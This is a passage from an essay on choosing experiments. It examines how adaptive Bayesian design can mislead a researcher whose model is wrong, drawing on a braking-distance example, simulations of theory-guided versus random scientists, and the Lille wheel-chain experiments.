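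$$EIG(x)=E_y\Big[KL\big(p(\theta\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

She then runs the experiment with the largest expected information gain. But to calculate that gain, she has to use her own model to judge which results are likely. As Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) note in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, she relies on the model both to choose the experiment and to interpret it.

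For example, suppose an engineer wants to predict a car's braking distance at any speed up to 100 km/h. The true distance grows with the square of the speed and is 50 metres at 100 km/h. She wrongly believes that it grows in proportion to speed, and wants to know how many metres each extra km/h adds. Her measurements are equally noisy at every speed, so a test at top speed tells her the most, and she runs all her tests there. On average the car takes 50 metres to stop, so she settles on half a metre per km/h. The table leaves out measurement noise and gives her long-run results:

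| Her tests | Distance she predicts at 100 km/h | Typical error on her own tests | Typical error over all speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 100 km/h | 50.0 m | 0 m | 9.1 m |
| Random speeds | 37.5 m | 5.6 m | 5.6 m |
| 90% at 100 km/h, 10% random | 49.6 m | 2.9 m | 8.9 m |

If she tests only at top speed, she predicts every test result correctly, but her predictions for other speeds are the worst. At 50 km/h she expects the car to need 25 metres to stop, twice the true distance. Her belief and her choice of test form a self-confirming equilibrium, because that test is the most informative one under her model and its results never contradict her.

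The engineer's few random tests would expose her mistake only if she looked at them separately, because her other tests outweigh them, as with the medical researcher who randomised only a tenth of her patients. This may be why making a tenth of the experiments random did not rescue the theory-guided agents in the simulations.

Testing at top speed works well when the model is right. If she knew that distance grows with the square of speed and needed to find only the multiplier, she would learn as much from one test at 100 km/h as from five at random speeds, and her predictions would be right at every speed.

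Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found the same pattern in simulations. The true relationship was a quadratic curve, and a simulated researcher made 100 observations, chosen either adaptively or at random. When her model was a quadratic or a more flexible cubic curve, both methods ended up predicting equally well, but adaptive design got there faster. When her model was a straight line, adaptive design predicted worse than random choice in the end, and the gap was larger the worse the line fitted the true curve.

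In regressions like these, the results do not affect which test comes next. The researcher could plan every test in advance, and even a surprising result would not lead the engineer to try a lower speed. Sloman and colleagues therefore also simulated a psychology experiment in which earlier answers do affect later questions. A researcher offers a person a series of gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the person accepts or refuses each one. The researcher assumes that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. If they do, she learns their preferences faster with adaptive design than by choosing gambles at random. If they instead follow prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, her predictions of their choices are worse with adaptive design than with random gambles.

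Sloman and colleagues suggest that researchers who doubt their models should assume more noise. When the straight-line model was set to assume ten times the true standard deviation, adaptive design no longer did worse. Part of this improvement comes from the scoring, which measures how improbable new data are under the model. Assuming ten times as much noise makes the penalty for the same miss a hundred times smaller. If the engineer assumed more noise, she would still test only at top speed and, in the long run, still predict 25 metres at 50 km/h, but with a wider, more honest margin of error.

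A better remedy is to change which experiments the model recommends. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a learner's average squared error into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best prediction rule her model allows and $\hat f$ the one she has learned. Then

$$E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]=E\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2E\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]$$

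For the engineer who tests only at top speed, the first part is 31 square metres, which no choice of tests could remove. The second is 52 square metres and comes from choosing tests badly. The third is zero, as it always is when someone fits a straight line this way and defines the best line as the one that fits best over all speeds. In more complicated models, the third part can be negative, when the learner's errors partly cancel the model's.

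Tang and colleagues propose choosing experiments that are informative, resemble the cases the researcher will later have to predict, and are likely to make the third part help. They tested the rule with misspecified models of a curve, hidden sound sources and how a drug passes through the body. In all three, experiments chosen this way led to better predictions than random choice or ordinary adaptive design.

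In the sound and drug tests, the winning rule also chose the least representative experiments of any method. So a researcher with a wrong model can do better than choosing experiments at random, and can sometimes learn more from a sample that doesn't mirror the world. But someone must tune the rule's settings, and Tang and colleagues have no principled way to do so yet. Others are still working on how to choose experiments when the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), for instance, treats the choice as a decision in which the researcher prepares for the worst case.

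### An exam that suits random choice

Dubova and colleagues test every theory on a representative sample of the world. Agents who choose experiments at random also learn from a representative sample, so the data they learn from are much like the data they are tested on. This gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with whether random choice is good science.

A different exam can reverse the ranking. If the engineer cared only about speeds between 80 and 100 km/h, her typical error would be 4.9 metres after testing only at top speed and 7.6 metres after testing at random speeds. Grading each agent on the whole world also penalises specialists. Ten agents who each understood a different tenth of the world perfectly would together know everything, but each could fail the exam. Dubova and colleagues looked at the group's average score and its best member's score, neither of which measures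 what the agents know together.

Even so, the exam alone cannot explain why random choice does better. The simulations with the right curve show that an agent whose theory could describe the world exactly would lose little in the long run by sampling unevenly. Random choice does better because the agents' theories are too simple for the world, as most scientific theories are. The agents' overconfidence does not depend on the debatable exam either, since an agent who had studied only tall aliens should not conclude from her own data that she understands the species.

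### Copying the theories that look best

In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) changed the test and added another way for false confidence to spread. Their simulated scientists tend to experiment where their theories have worked before, and they can copy parts of each other's theories, roughly as a researcher might borrow an equation from a colleague. Scientists whose theories fit the available data badly are the most likely to copy. "Success bias" is how strongly the scientists prefer theories that appear to fit well.

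The world has between three and eight variables, with patches of regularity surrounded by noise. In each of 2,301 simulations, between 20 and 200 scientists ran 2,500 experiments in all. Scientists overrated their theories even in the 268 simulations without copying, and they did so more when the world had more variables. Success bias widened the gap between perceived and actual success. The table shows how it correlated with the quality of theories, where a positive number means that quality was higher when success bias was stronger:

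| Quality of theories | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Average, as scientists perceive it | +0.17 |
| Average, in fact | −0.05 |
| Best quarter, in fact | −0.57 |
| Worst quarter, in fact | +0.36 |

Copying hardly changed the actual average quality of theories; success bias accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation in it. It did make theories more alike. Scientists with poor theories replaced them with better ones, but fewer scientists were left to develop an unusual theory that might have turned out best. Louis and Dubova argue that this trade-off is bad for science, where progress depends on the best ideas. It would suit work where avoiding failure matters most.

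One problem is that the scientists cannot tell which theories are worth copying. A theory with more hidden units can fit noise, which makes it look successful. When theories had as many hidden units as the model allowed, a scientist's influence was not detectably related to the quality of her theory.

Louis and Dubova then had an algorithm search for the settings that would make theories look most successful. It chose strong success bias and the most complex theories. Compared with randomly chosen settings, the algorithm's choices ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success. Louis and Dubova describe this as scientists optimising their own behaviour, but the algorithm set one policy for everyone and maximised the group's perceived success. Scientists who each looked after their own reputation might choose different settings.

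Louis and Dubova also compared how unequally influence was distributed under these settings with how unequally citations are distributed among real scientists. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), the simulations scored 0.69 and five real fields scored between 0.63 and 0.80. They acknowledge that citations are unequal for many other reasons, so this similarity is weak evidence that real scientists copy success in the same way.

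Their exam is meant to be fairer to specialists. They draw 1,000 points from the world, assign each to the community whose experiments are nearest to it on average, and grade a theory only on its own community's points. The gap persists, so it is not caused only by testing specialists on the whole world. But every point goes to some community, however far away, so even if all the scientists crowd into one corner, the rest of the world is still divided between them. Copying also changes who belongs to which community, and therefore which points a theory is graded on, so its effect on the best theories is hard to separate from its effect on the exam.

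The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because Louis and Dubova measure perceived success by average error and actual success by average percentage error. The correlations in the table avoid this problem, since each uses only one of the two measures.

### Choosing at random from what?

Agents in these simulations can choose at random because they are given a list of everything they could do, which real scientists don't have. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2022), in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, pointed out that to sample a space at random, a researcher needs at least an implicit theory of what the space contains. In Hullman's own field, the study of how people read charts, a researcher would need a list of all possible charts, tasks and kinds of data to pick an experiment at random. Deciding what to include would bring back the hunches she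 was trying to set aside.

Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly neutral experiments are probably unachievable, but that perfect attempts at falsification may be too. She added that she and her co-authors had expected falsification and crucial experiments to produce the best theories, but found no setting in which theory-guided agents did better.

However, the settings they searched are all simplified in that every experiment costs the same and nobody can invent an instrument that measures a new property. A theory may be most useful for choosing experiments when it leads scientists to measure something nobody had thought of measuring, and these agents' theories cannot do that.

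Random experiments can also miss rare phenomena. If something interesting happens in one experiment in a thousand, 300 random experiments have only a 26% chance of finding it. Missing it would barely lower the score on an exam covering the whole world, because it makes up only a thousandth of the questions. Another commenter compared looking at data without a theory to listening for a radio transmitter that keeps switching frequency, where someone who doesn't know the pattern hears only noise, however long she listens.

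Random choice is more practical when researchers already agree on what the possibilities are. A third commenter, Sandro, recalled a dispute among economists about whether people in experiments play games as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts, with each player choosing the best response to the others' choices. Economists on each side kept finding support for their view because they picked games that suited it. Some researchers responded by testing the theory on randomly selected games.

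Hullman favours a similar compromise: define the range of cases that a theory is supposed to cover, and sample from that. She gives an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. To show that people are overconfident, a researcher might ask a trick question, such as whether Rome or New York lies further south. Most people get this wrong because Rome is warmer, though it lies further north. A researcher who instead drew pairs at random from all the world's large cities would learn how overconfident people usually are. She would still need a theory to decide that cities were worth asking about.

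### Weights on a wheel

A 2019 experiment with people shows how a theory can narrow what its holder tries. Maxime Derex and colleagues had students in Lille adjust four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel turns more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off to one side. Each student had five tries and then passed their last two designs, with the speeds, to the next student in a chain of five. In half of the 28 chains, students also passed on a written theory.

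Wheels got faster along the chains whether or not students passed on theories. In the chains without theories, the average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour (the maximum was about 154). But students at the end of those chains were no better than those at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

The theories changed what students tried. Fifteen students inherited a theory about keeping weights near the axle and built mostly balanced wheels. They came to understand the effect of moving weights inwards better than students without a theory did, but understood the effect of the centre of mass less well. The reverse was true for the 17 who inherited a theory about the centre of mass.

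A theory could have this effect by making students overlook evidence in front of them, or by leading them to build wheels that never produced it. Some students who had inherited no theory also built only balanced wheels, and their understanding was lopsided in the same way. This suggests that the choice of wheels was responsible, as in a belief-data loop. But the groups are small, and these students may have chosen balanced wheels because of a theory of their own.

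The narrowing did not make the wheels slower. The blogger johnswentworth (2018), in *The Valley of Bad Theory*, wrote that the chains without theories had performed better, but a commenter pointed out that the two kinds of chain did about equally well. The post could still be right in its main idea that people do well with no theory, because they keep what works, and very well with a complete one, but badly with a partial theory they trust too much. The experiment cannot test this properly because only six students inherited a theory that covered both factors. Derex and colleagues expect partial theories to do more harm in problems with many factors, where understanding one factor better would not make up for neglecting the rest.

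Students without a theory did not choose at random either. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin observed in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided the designs that were bad in every respect. The comparison is therefore between people with a written theory and people with ordinary intuitions, and it provides little evidence about how well random choice would have done.

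Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, partly repeated the study with 90 people in Gothenburg and were more positive about theories. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and people who wrote better ones tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were related to neither theory quality nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test is flawed, because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing pictures of them. If so, the lopsided scores in Lille are a less reliable measure of what students understood, though the record of which wheels they built is unaffected. Högberg and colleagues also think that reading an inherited theory improved people's understanding. Their experiment cannot show this, because every chain passed on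 designs along with theories, and people may have learned from the designs.
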